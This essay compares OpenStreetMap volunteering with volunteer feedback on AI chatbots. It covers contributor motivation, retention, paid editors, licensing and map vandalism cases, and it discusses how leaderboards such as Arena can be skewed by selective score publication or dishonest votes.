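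This is a problem for preference votes even if the voters are perfectly representative. If all four answers to a grieving person are secular, somebody who would have liked a religious one can't vote for it. When the researchers had models write four answers independently, an average of only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Asking the models to write the four together and represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

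Training on the more varied answers also worked better. Training a model towards a particular set of values had little effect with the usual kind of answers, but with varied answers, the trained model's responses fitted those values better than the original model's in about 70–90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from more varied answers, but not that people would be happier with the trained models, because an AI judge both chose the preferred answers and assessed the results.

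A volunteer project could easily copy this method, since it only changes the instructions to the model. Recruiting a balanced group without pay would be much harder.

### What people want from AI

People may disagree even when they use the same words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short written answers about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Some who asked for it wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing.

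People wanted opposite things on some subjects. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. Many requests also came with conditions, such as avoiding rude language unless the user asks for it, and people can't easily express those conditions by voting between two answers.

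With other factors held constant, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a helpful or friendly AI, and people with a graduate degree were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these results as exploratory.

The percentages show how many participants mentioned each view, not how many held it, since someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few were from poorer countries. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49).

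Even a fully representative vote wouldn't resolve these disagreements. Among people with a clear view on whether AI should seem human, 63% were in favour. If they voted accordingly, a single reward model would favour human-like answers for everybody, including the 37% who objected. Developers could instead let each user choose, as the personalised models suggested by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale would allow. Safety restrictions are harder to personalise, because an answer that helps one user may endanger somebody else.

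The researchers also checked a random sample of 50 conversations between participants and chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. People who want the truth can still vote for a false answer, so a project that asks a representative group how a chatbot should handle disputed claims would also need people who know the subject to check the claims.

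## Why people contribute without pay, and when they stop

A volunteer project can recruit a good mix of people and lose most of them within weeks. An AI system may stay in use for years, and somebody has to keep checking it throughout. Mapping researchers have studied why volunteers start and how many return.

### What mappers say moves them

In *Motivation for Open Collaboration*, Budhathoki and Haythornthwaite (2013) asked 444 OSM contributors how important 39 possible reasons for mapping were to them. Ackland and Basiri (2026) list the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, in *From Missingness to Motivation*. Belief in the project's goals scored 6.14, altruism 5.73, confidence in one's local knowledge 5.58, learning 5.29 and a personal need for the map 5.2. Personal promotion scored 4.04, and money scored lowest at 2.14.

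Casual mappers cared more about the principle that map data should be free. Serious mappers cared more about the community, learning, local knowledge and, to a small extent, their careers. But people may come to value a community because they have spent years in it, so the survey doesn't show whether a friendlier forum would turn casual mappers into serious ones.

People also tend to give flattering reasons in surveys, and these answers are more than a decade old. At that time, many mappers could still find unmapped streets near home, which is much harder now in well-mapped countries. Montani (2026), in *Why do you contribute to OSM?*, planned a panel at OSM's annual conference to help draft a new survey.

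Ackland and Basiri point out that the state of the map affects who joins. Somebody notices a mistake on their street and opens an account to fix it, so newcomers have less reason to start when the map has few mistakes. When OSM imported official data on American roads in 2008, critics worried that this would use up the easy first tasks. AI feedback could have the same problem. As chatbots improve, volunteers will have to read more good answers for every bad one they find. Humanitarian mappers disliked a similar experience, opening tasks with almost nothing to map.

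Mappers can also see their work take effect, because a corrected street name enters the database at once. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on an AI's answer usually doesn't find out whether anyone looked at it.

### Who comes back

In *Analysing Volunteer Engagement in Humanitarian Mapping*, Dittus, Quattrone and Capra followed 1,570 people, starting with each person's first contribution to a HOT project. They compared three campaigns that together included 99 projects. The response to Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 was a short emergency effort. The response to the West African Ebola outbreak ran from early 2014 to early 2015, with a break. Missing Maps, launched in November 2014, maps vulnerable regions before a disaster and holds regular mapathons, events where people map together.

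| Campaign | First-time contributors | New to OSM | Active on day 2 | Active in month 2 | Active in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon Haiyan | 481 | 31% | 26.8% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Ebola | 881 | 53% | 27.2% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Missing Maps | 208 | 73% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

The activity figures are medians across each campaign's projects. At these rates, a project would have to recruit about 5,700 newcomers through a campaign like Missing Maps, or about 10,900 through one like the Haiyan response, to have 500 people still active in their third month.

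Experienced mappers were generally a little more likely to return, but the Haiyan group had the most experience and the lowest long-term retention. Few Missing Maps volunteers came back the next day, but almost as many were active two months later. Dittus and colleagues think this is because people waited for the next mapathon.

The campaigns differed in other ways too. Aid organisations coordinated much of the Ebola and Missing Maps work, and may have brought in their existing supporters. HOT was also running far fewer projects in early 2014 than a year later, so Haiyan volunteers had fewer to return to. The study counted only returns to HOT, so a Haiyan volunteer who went back to mapping their home town counted as lost. But this can't fully explain Haiyan's low retention, because retention was also lowest for Haiyan among people who had never edited OSM before.

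Task design mattered less than the researchers had expected. In Missing Maps, newcomers worked longer in their first two days if a project asked them to map fewer kinds of object. The researchers found no such link in the other campaigns, and no sign that more guidance kept people working longer in any of them.

Dittus, Quattrone and Capra (2016), in *Social contribution settings and newcomer retention in humanitarian crowd mapping*, also studied hundreds of first-time participants who mapped alongside others. Newcomers were more likely to return when the group met regularly and mixed beginners with experienced mappers. Food breaks and technical trouble made little difference. The researchers suggest that these gatherings attract people who were already interested, which may explain some of the effect.

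Across OSM, the number of active mappers has held up better than the number of new ones. *How many people are contributing to OSM?*, by piebro, puts the number of active mappers at around 45,000 a month since 2016, with a slow decline in newcomers. SimonPoole's *The 20% drop in new contributors (preliminary analysis)* (2023) reported a sharper fall in newcomers for 2022. HeiGIT's figure of around 50,000 active contributors a month in 2025 suggests that the total has not collapsed.

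Even when the overall total is stable, mapping in a particular place can depend on very few people. nukeador, then a research lead at HOT, looked for edits that probably required local knowledge and not just a satellite image. In Nepal, Kenya and Senegal, three people in each country made half of these edits in 2022. If one of them loses interest, much of the local updating may stop. The figures include people who map for an employer, so some of these mappers may not be volunteers.

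### Praise, thanks and ranks

Martin Dittus also read 1,300 messages from validators to first-time HOT mappers and published early results in *Validation feedback can provide important social affirmation* (dekstop, 2017). Among newcomers who mapped for less than 75 minutes on their first day, those whose first message contained praise, thanks or encouragement had a 20% lower risk of quitting at any given time. Feedback that arrived within 28 hours was associated with a similar reduction. If 10% of comparable newcomers would otherwise have stayed to the end of a given period, a 20% lower risk would raise that share to about 16% (0.1^0.8 ≈ 0.16).

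Criticism had no significant effect on average, perhaps because validators sent it privately and were usually polite. One commenter pointed out that many newcomers never log in again, so they can't have read the message. The commenter also suggested that people who map well from the start may both earn more praise and enjoy the work more. Dittus had adjusted for how much newcomers mapped at first and which project they joined, but agreed that only an experiment could confirm the link.

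*Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (Citizens and Technology Lab, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which volunteers thanked more than 2,700 Wikipedia editors across four languages. In the preliminary results, these editors stayed active for longer, spent more time editing and sent 61% more thanks to others.

Changing the software has helped less. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a page that gave new editors on 27 Wikipedias suggested tasks, help and a mentor to contact. A controlled experiment found only modest gains.

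HOT gives its mappers ranks, which seem to bring some of them back. Urrea and Yoo (2023), in *The role of volunteer experience on performance on online volunteering platforms*, analysed 5,162 Tasking Manager projects with 96,450 volunteers. Volunteers returned sooner when they were close to a new rank, but this effect weakened as they gained experience. Experience also helped projects get finished, with diminishing returns.

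This suggests that a project needs a core of experienced contributors but gains little if everyone is experienced. Ranks are a poor way to keep that core, however, because the advanced mappers who do nearly all the validation have no higher rank to reach.

An AI feedback project could easily copy the messages by thanking people within a day of a fault report and later telling them what the developer did about it. Awarding points for the number of ratings is riskier, because it rewards someone who clicks quickly as much as someone who reads both answers.

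### Paid mappers

Companies began editing OSM in 2014, mostly to improve data they use in their own products. BloombergQuint's *Inside the 'Wikipedia of Maps,' Tensions Grow Over Corporate Influence* reports that company staff added or changed 1.7 million features in 2015 and 9.9 million in 2018.

Company staff who edit OpenStreetMap have worked mainly on roads. *Curious Cases of Corporations in OpenStreetMap* (2020) found that they had made the most recent edit to nearly 17% of the world's road network, measured by length. A road that a volunteer drew would count if a company later corrected its speed limit, so the figure doesn't show how much of the network companies drew.

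Veselovsky, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *An Automated Approach to Identifying Corporate Editing*, estimated the companies' share of edits from 2018 to June 2021:

| Type of edit | Share by company mappers |
|---|---|
| All edits | 13% |
| Roads | 29% |
| Buildings | 8.5% |
| Amenities, such as cafés | 3% |

The researchers trained a model to recognise company mappers, who tend to edit during office hours from Monday to Friday and across many parts of the world. It recognised 2,266 of 2,393 known company mappers and flagged another 350 people. Some of those 350 worked for the United Nations or mapped regularly for HOT, so the estimates may include a few people with no link to a company.

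The companies' share of all edits grew from about 5% in 2018 to nearly 20% in the first half of 2021. HeiGIT's *New paper "Corporate Mapping in OpenStreetMap"* reports that their output has fallen since then, although more company mappers are active.

Today's map, especially its roads, is therefore not evidence of what volunteers alone can do. The objection is weaker for cafés and other amenities. It also hardly affects two of the main accuracy tests, since Haklay's English road data dates from 2008 and volunteers tagged the typhoon damage in the Philippines in 2013, before company teams arrived.

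Volunteers trace buildings for humanitarian maps without pay, but the mapping still depends on money because HOT has paid staff. One staff member wrote in *Impact of the USA's foreign aid obliteration?* that the donors behind a single programme, Audacious, had provided most of HOT's funding from 2020 to 2025.

Some mappers worry that paid teams will overshadow volunteers. A team can map thousands of kilometres of road in a year, and may put its employer's priorities ahead of local residents' priorities. But companies often work in countries with large gaps in the map, and they also sponsor conferences and supply software and data.

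The OpenStreetMap Foundation responded in 2018 with its Organised Editing Guidelines, which cover companies and other organised groups. The Foundation asks each team to publish a summary of its work and a list of its mappers, and asks each mapper to name the team on their profile. Veselovsky and colleagues found that most company edits seemed to follow the guidelines, but the lists are scattered across websites and have no standard format. One team put its logo on its members' profiles instead of its name, so a text search would miss the affiliation.

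AI feedback would benefit from a similar rule. If each rating were labeled as coming from a volunteer, a paid rater or a developer's employee, researchers could at least tell what the volunteers had contributed.

### Who can use the work

OSM publishes its data under the Open Database Licence, which lets anyone use the data, even for profit, if they credit OSM. Anyone who publicly uses an altered version of the database must also offer that version on the same terms, a condition called share-alike. A mapper's work may therefore help a taxi company, but the mapper and everybody else can use it too.

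People who give feedback on AI work under very different terms:

| Project | What contributors get | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| OSM | A free map | Anyone, on share-alike terms |
| OpenAssistant | An open dataset | Anyone |
| compar:IA | Free use of AI models | Anyone, except for conversations withheld for privacy |
| Arena | Free use of AI models | Arena and its customers, with some votes released to the public |
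| ChatGPT's feedback buttons | Perhaps a better chatbot | OpenAI |

Most AI feedback is closer to the last two rows. Mappers told Budhathoki and Haythornthwaite that free data was among their main reasons for contributing, and that reason doesn't apply to a private company's feedback button. Less is known about why people vote on AI answers. Some want free access to the models or are curious which one does better, and others click because a button appears.

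Volunteers can be unhappy even when their work is openly licensed. In *The Realienation of the Commons*, McDowell and Vetter (2024) compare Wikipedia, which has a share-alike licence, with its sister project Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone may use without conditions or even credit. They argue that the lack of conditions lets technology companies turn volunteers' work into products and give nothing back. They cite interviews in which some Wikidata contributors disliked working for free to enrich companies such as Google. Contributors also often don't know who uses their data. McDowell and Vetter suggest that this may discourage them, but that finding out the user is Google may discourage them too.

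A share-alike licence might not solve this for AI feedback. Lawyers still disagree about whether a trained model counts as an altered version of its training data. If it doesn't, a company could train on openly licensed votes and keep the model to itself.

### The charge of unpaid labour

Critics can object that visitors to Arena compare answers for free, much the same job that developers pay professional raters to do, and that a company sells evaluations based on the result.

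Defenders can reply that visitors get free use of expensive models in return. That is reasonable for Arena, where voting is the point of the site, but less convincing for someone who already pays for a chatbot and also rates its answers. The reward is also only loosely tied to the contribution, because someone who votes once gets the same access as someone who votes a thousand times.

Defenders can also point out that nobody has to click, but consent means more when people know what they are agreeing to. An OSM mapper opens an account to contribute to a public map. Someone who clicks thumbs-down may only want to complain about a bad answer, and may not realise that a developer could use the click to train its next model. A short notice beside the button explaining this would fix much of the problem.

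Releasing the data openly goes further, because the public also benefits. Companies can still profit from the data, as they can under the licences of OSM and Wikipedia. Open release also raises a privacy problem that mapping projects mostly avoid, because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships. A project would have to leave out some conversations or ask for permission to publish each one.

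The most direct reply is to pay people. At $28 an hour, the lowest rate Community Alignment's annotators earned, a voter would earn about 23 cents for a 30-second vote. A million votes would cost roughly $233,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But for a casual voter, the payment would hardly be worth the trouble of claiming it. It makes more sense to pay people who do hours of demanding work, and to give occasional voters clear terms and access to the results.

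The objection is strongest when a company keeps both the data and the profit, and the contributors don't know they are contributing. A volunteer project that publishes its findings would avoid most of the objection.

### Does pay drive volunteers away?

Small payments can reduce effort. In a 2000 experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli school students collected money for charity door to door. Students offered a bonus worth 1% of what they raised collected less than those offered no bonus. Those offered 10% collected more than the 1% group, but no more than the group offered nothing. One explanation is that a small payment leads people to see the task as a badly paid job instead of a good deed.

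The evidence from mapping instead concerns what happens to volunteers when other people get paid. The study that HeiGIT summarises found no consistent sign that company mapping discouraged other mappers in the United Arab Emirates, Colombia, Vietnam and Mexico. Veselovsky and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it may even help, because volunteers fill in details once somebody has drawn the roads. These findings don't show what would happen if OSM offered its own volunteers money. The volunteers' low score for money in the 2013 survey doesn't either, since people who map for other reasons might still welcome payment, or might resent it.

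An AI feedback project could avoid most of this risk by paying for work that volunteers rarely want to do. For OpenAssistant, that would have meant running the servers and the moderation teams.

### How AI affects volunteer communities

AI could either attract volunteers or discourage them. Ackland and Basiri suggest that people tired of machine-written text may value a map that they can check by walking down the street. But they also expect that correcting large amounts of poor AI output would demoralise mappers, and that good AI output could leave them with less to do. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the effect is hard to measure in OSM, which has no consistent way to label AI-assisted edits.

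Volunteers introduced to Rapid mapped somewhat less on average, though the most experienced mapped more. Community Notes has gained many more notes to review but hardly any extra ratings.

Wikipedia may have trouble recruiting new contributors. McDowell and Vetter cite 2017 research that found that Google sent Wikipedia most of its readers, and that some of those readers became editors or donors. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed to generative AI and social media. Someone who gets a fact from Wikipedia through a chatbot's summary doesn't see Wikipedia's edit button.

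Chatbots don't have this difficulty, because they can show a feedback button to every user. It would be harder for an oversight project to persuade some of those users to come back next month and check answers they didn't ask for.

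## Manipulation: vandalism on the map and distorted votes on AI

Manipulation means contributing something to distort the result, such as adding a nonexistent park to a map or voting for an AI answer one believes is worse. People who make honest mistakes or hold unusual opinions are sincere, but a single vote can look the same in all three cases. A rater who picks the answer that most people reject may have misread it, want to promote a company's model, or like it better.

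Mappers can often tell whether an edit is wrong by checking the place, but they still have to work out why somebody made it. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* reserves the word for people who intentionally ignore the community's norms, and advises mappers to assume good faith at first. Neis (2017), in *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, commented on 283 suspicious changesets over about a month and classed 45% of them as related to vandalism. The people who had made the edits sent only 20 replies, and a common one was that they hadn't known their changes would go into the live database.

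### How common vandalism is

An estimate for 2018 put vandalism at 0.2% of changesets. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* counts 895 users whom OSM blocked for vandalism between January and late October 2023. In the same period, more than 130,000 people made their first edit. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022) collected over 18,000 examples of vandalism, by more than 8,000 users, from edits that other mappers had reversed. These figures leave out vandalism that nobody noticed, such as a believable but false house number.

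*Towards Automatic Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2012) examined 204 blocked users and found 51 cases of damage to the map data, about three-quarters of them by newcomers. Mappers reversed 63% of the cases within a day and 76.5% within two days, but the slowest repair took 29 days.

### Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around to catch virtual creatures, uses OpenStreetMap (OSM) as its background map. Footpaths on the map influence where creatures appear, and land use influences which kinds appear. OSM reports that many players added real buildings and roads, while others invented parks or deleted schools to improve their game.

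In *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap* (2019), Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues searched for changesets in which a mapper said they were undoing Pokémon-related edits, then traced the original edits. They found 676 vandals, with a median account age of 35 minutes, and 148 people who repaired the damage, with a median account age of 4.8 years. In *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (2020), the researchers add that repairs got faster over time and that a dedicated group kept making them, while individual vandals soon stopped.

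The median repair took 8.5 hours, but the mean was about 19 days because some damage lasted much longer, in one case about two years. The mean matters more to people who use the map. If ten vandalism changesets arrived each day, about 190 would be on the map at any time (10 × 19), even though mappers fixed half of them within 8.5 hours. The real mean is probably higher, since the study could include only vandalism that somebody had already found.

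### The defacement of New York

On 10 August 2018, an OSM user replaced the names of New York and several of its landmarks with neo-Nazi and other far-right memes. Mappers quickly reversed the edits and blocked the user. But as The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) recounts, the edits had already entered the review system of Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses. On 30 August, an anti-Semitic name for the city appeared in Snapchat, Citi Bike and Foursquare.

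Mapbox's software had flagged the change, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. Villarreal (2018), in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, reports that the same person had attempted more than 80 changes. According to Gundersen, in *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Mapbox blocked all the others. The name stayed up for four hours. VentureBeat reported that apps using Mapbox had over 420 million monthly users. Most of them won't have looked at New York in those hours.

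Gundersen, who ran Mapbox, wrote that the company had allowed one person to be a single point of failure and would add further reviews. If two reviewers each missed 1% of vandalism and their mistakes were independent, only 0.01% would get past both. But Mapbox checked about 70,000 changes a day and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism, or one for every 1,400 changes, so two reviewers may well both get used to approving harmless changes and miss the same bad one.

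A member of OSM's Data Working Group told TechSpot that OSM had fixed the name promptly and that the affected products were using an old copy. This is possible because reversing an edit in OSM does not change copies that other people have already made.

### Israel, South Korea and the return of Pokémon

In October 2023, during the war that followed the Hamas attack, three new accounts began deleting and distorting map data across Israel. *What happens when VGI is threatened* (Grinberger and Minghini, 2024) describes how more new accounts replaced the banned ones and made tens of thousands of similar edits. The vandals deleted most of the data for Tel Aviv, and their scripts distorted features as far away as Crete and Turkey. The Data Working Group, a volunteer body that deals with serious vandalism, reversed the edits.

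OSM then limited how much a new account could change. On their first day, newcomers could make 1,000 edits an hour, roughly enough for 200 buildings, and the limit rose to 100,000 an hour over the first week. HeiGIT tested this rule on edits from 2023. It would have stopped 3,304 newcomers, of whom 58% were mapping for HOT and only 294 were among the 895 users blocked for vandalism. The rule looks better when measured by changesets, since 69% of those it would have stopped came from accounts that no longer existed, some of which probably belonged to vandals.

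HeiGIT recommended a limit of 2,000 or 2,500 edits an hour. At 2,000, the number of HOT volunteers affected would fall from 1,904 to 312. Two years later, the limit was still affecting honest mappers. Woazboat (2025), in *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, describes a mapper with a new account whose upload of about 1,100 objects scrambled buildings, presumably because the server had blocked part of the upload.

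Pokémon vandalism returned in 2024, when players added false beaches. They wanted to catch rare creatures, according to a report by the news site 404 Media, relayed in Slashdot's *Pokemon Go Players Are Vandalizing Real Maps With Fake Data*. In 2026, South Korean media claimed that OSM had leaked the locations of military bases, and a wave of vandalism followed. In *Wikipedia Editor Battles Vandalism Wave on South Korean Maps*, shortrounddev2 describes undoing hundreds of changes and getting more than 50 accounts banned.

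Some people who damage the map think they are defending it. In March 2026, a mapper deleted a military base, apparently because a foreigner had added it. Ramm restored the base and blocked the account for four days. In the block message, *recoverpoint blocked by woodpeck*, Ramm explained that anyone may map what is clearly visible in aerial images, and that local people need a good reason to delete it.

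### What protects the map

OSM's public edit history shows what changed, who changed it and what was there before. Restoring the earlier version is fairly simple unless somebody has edited the same feature since. In doubtful cases, the wiki advises asking the mapper who made the edit and waiting a day or two for an answer. If the damage is plainly malicious, mappers reverse it before asking about it.

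Some experienced mappers watch a neighbourhood and check newcomers' edits there. The forum discussion *Cyber attacks in the OSM space* describes the first line of defence against persistent vandals as a fairly small group of skilled mappers with specialised tools. The Data Working Group can also block accounts, often starting with a zero-hour block that ends as soon as the person logs in and reads the message.

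Software helps by flagging unusual edits. In *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, Seto (2026) studied a tool that flags changesets for reasons such as deleting more than 1,000 objects or mentioning Pokémon in the comment. It flagged 34% of 740,038 Japanese changesets, most often because the mapper was new. If 0.2% of changesets were vandalism and the tool caught all of it, only about one flag in 170 would point to a vandal, and people would still have to check the rest.

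These protections depend on different things:

| Protection | Does somebody have to see the edit? | Does the edit have to be reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Public edit history | Yes | No |
| Local watchers | Yes | Yes, to repair the damage |
| Automated flags | Only the software | No |
| Restoring an earlier version | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking an account | Yes, to identify the vandal | No, but a block only prevents further damage |
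| Hourly limit on edits | No | No |

### Why a false vote is harder to repair

The hourly limit would be the easiest of these protections to copy for AI feedback, because it doesn't require anyone to judge individual votes. The others are harder to copy because votes are usually anonymous to the public, so other volunteers can't ask a voter to explain a strange choice. (OSM banned anonymous edits in 2009 for much the same reason.) A vote also changes nothing that the public can see, whereas a false park appears on the map.

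How easily a false vote can be undone depends on how it was used. If Arena found false votes, it could delete them and recalculate its ranking. Training is much harder to undo, because a developer can't simply remove one vote from a trained model. The developer has to delete the vote from the data and train again, or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Returning to an earlier version also loses any good changes made since, as would happen if OSM removed a false street by restoring last month's map of the whole world.

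Copies of the data would cause the same trouble as in New York. Once a project publishes its votes, other developers may train on them, and correcting the original dataset won't change models they have already trained.

A feedback project could make repairs easier by storing each vote with its date and a private account number, checking votes before training on them, and keeping the previous model. It could also ask users to include the conversation in fault reports, if they agree to share it, so that other volunteers can check the reports.

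### Choosing which scores to publish

A ranking can be misleading even if every voter is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million Arena votes and 243 models, and found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Over three months, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image ranking. Google tested ten in the same period.

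This raises scores because each one is partly luck. If N equally good versions have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of σ points, the highest score is too high by this much on average:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | If σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 20 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

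LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and let any company test as many versions as it had room for on Arena. LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and estimated that the gain from testing 50 versions was about 11 points after 3,000 votes and shrank to zero as new votes arrived.

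The overlap doesn't rebut the criticism. A 17-point gap between identical models can easily arise by chance, but a company that may publish only the higher score benefits from it every time. LMArena is right that new votes dilute this advantage, but they do so slowly. If Arena pooled all votes equally, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be about seven points after another 2,000.

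LMArena also had a fair objection to a simulation in the paper, which seemed to show gains of 50 to 100 points. The size of those gains depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would differ. The simulation therefore shows that choosing the version with the best score inflates that score, but not by how much on Arena.

A company can also learn what Arena's visitors like, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI judge marks that test, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

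Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI had tested.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting private tests to, for example, three versions at a time. Like OSM's edit history, permanent publication would let readers see the failed attempts as well as the winner. LMArena promised weaker measures, including clear labels for retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would also mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

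### Defending a public vote

Researchers have also found that a fairly small number of dishonest votes can rig a public voting leaderboard. Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. It has also blocked bots, limited how fast people can vote and looked for suspicious voters. Later, it began adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

If a project screens out everyone who often disagrees with the majority, it loses manipulators but also honest people who have unusual tastes or know something the others don't. It is safer to look for signs unrelated to opinion, such as one person using many accounts. Community Notes uses a different defence, in which one side's votes alone can't get a note displayed.

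Test questions with known answers catch careless raters more reliably than dishonest ones, who can answer the obvious tests correctly and lie elsewhere. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023* describes a similar trick by a vandal in Germany, who seems to have made legitimate-looking edits only as cover for childish ones.

### What a manipulator stands to gain

Most map vandals gain very little. One mapper in *Cyber attacks in the OSM space* attributes the attacks so far to nationalism and to people sulking after a ban. Pokémon players who vandalized the map gained only virtual creatures. *Defacing the map* (2014) describes spam as one of the most threatening kinds of map vandalism because spammers do it for profit.

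A place at the top of Arena can be worth far more, since every major AI lab uses the ranking. Influence over a model's training could be worth more still if it made a chatbot favour one company's products in millions of conversations. Manipulation pays when:

chance of success × value of success > cost

If the top place were worth $1 million to a company and an attempt had a 10% chance of success, the company could spend anything under $100,000 and still expect to profit. OSM's fast repairs are therefore weak evidence that volunteers could protect AI feedback, because most of the vandals that mappers deal with opened their accounts the same day, and a company with a budget could be far more patient.

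Logins and voting limits make manipulation harder, and careful checking makes it less likely to succeed. Organisers can also reduce the reward for it. Juhász and colleagues quote a statement that Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go, was changing the game to penalise areas where players had tried to cheat. Arena could do something similar by listing models with nearly equal scores as tied, so that a few extra points would no longer win first place.
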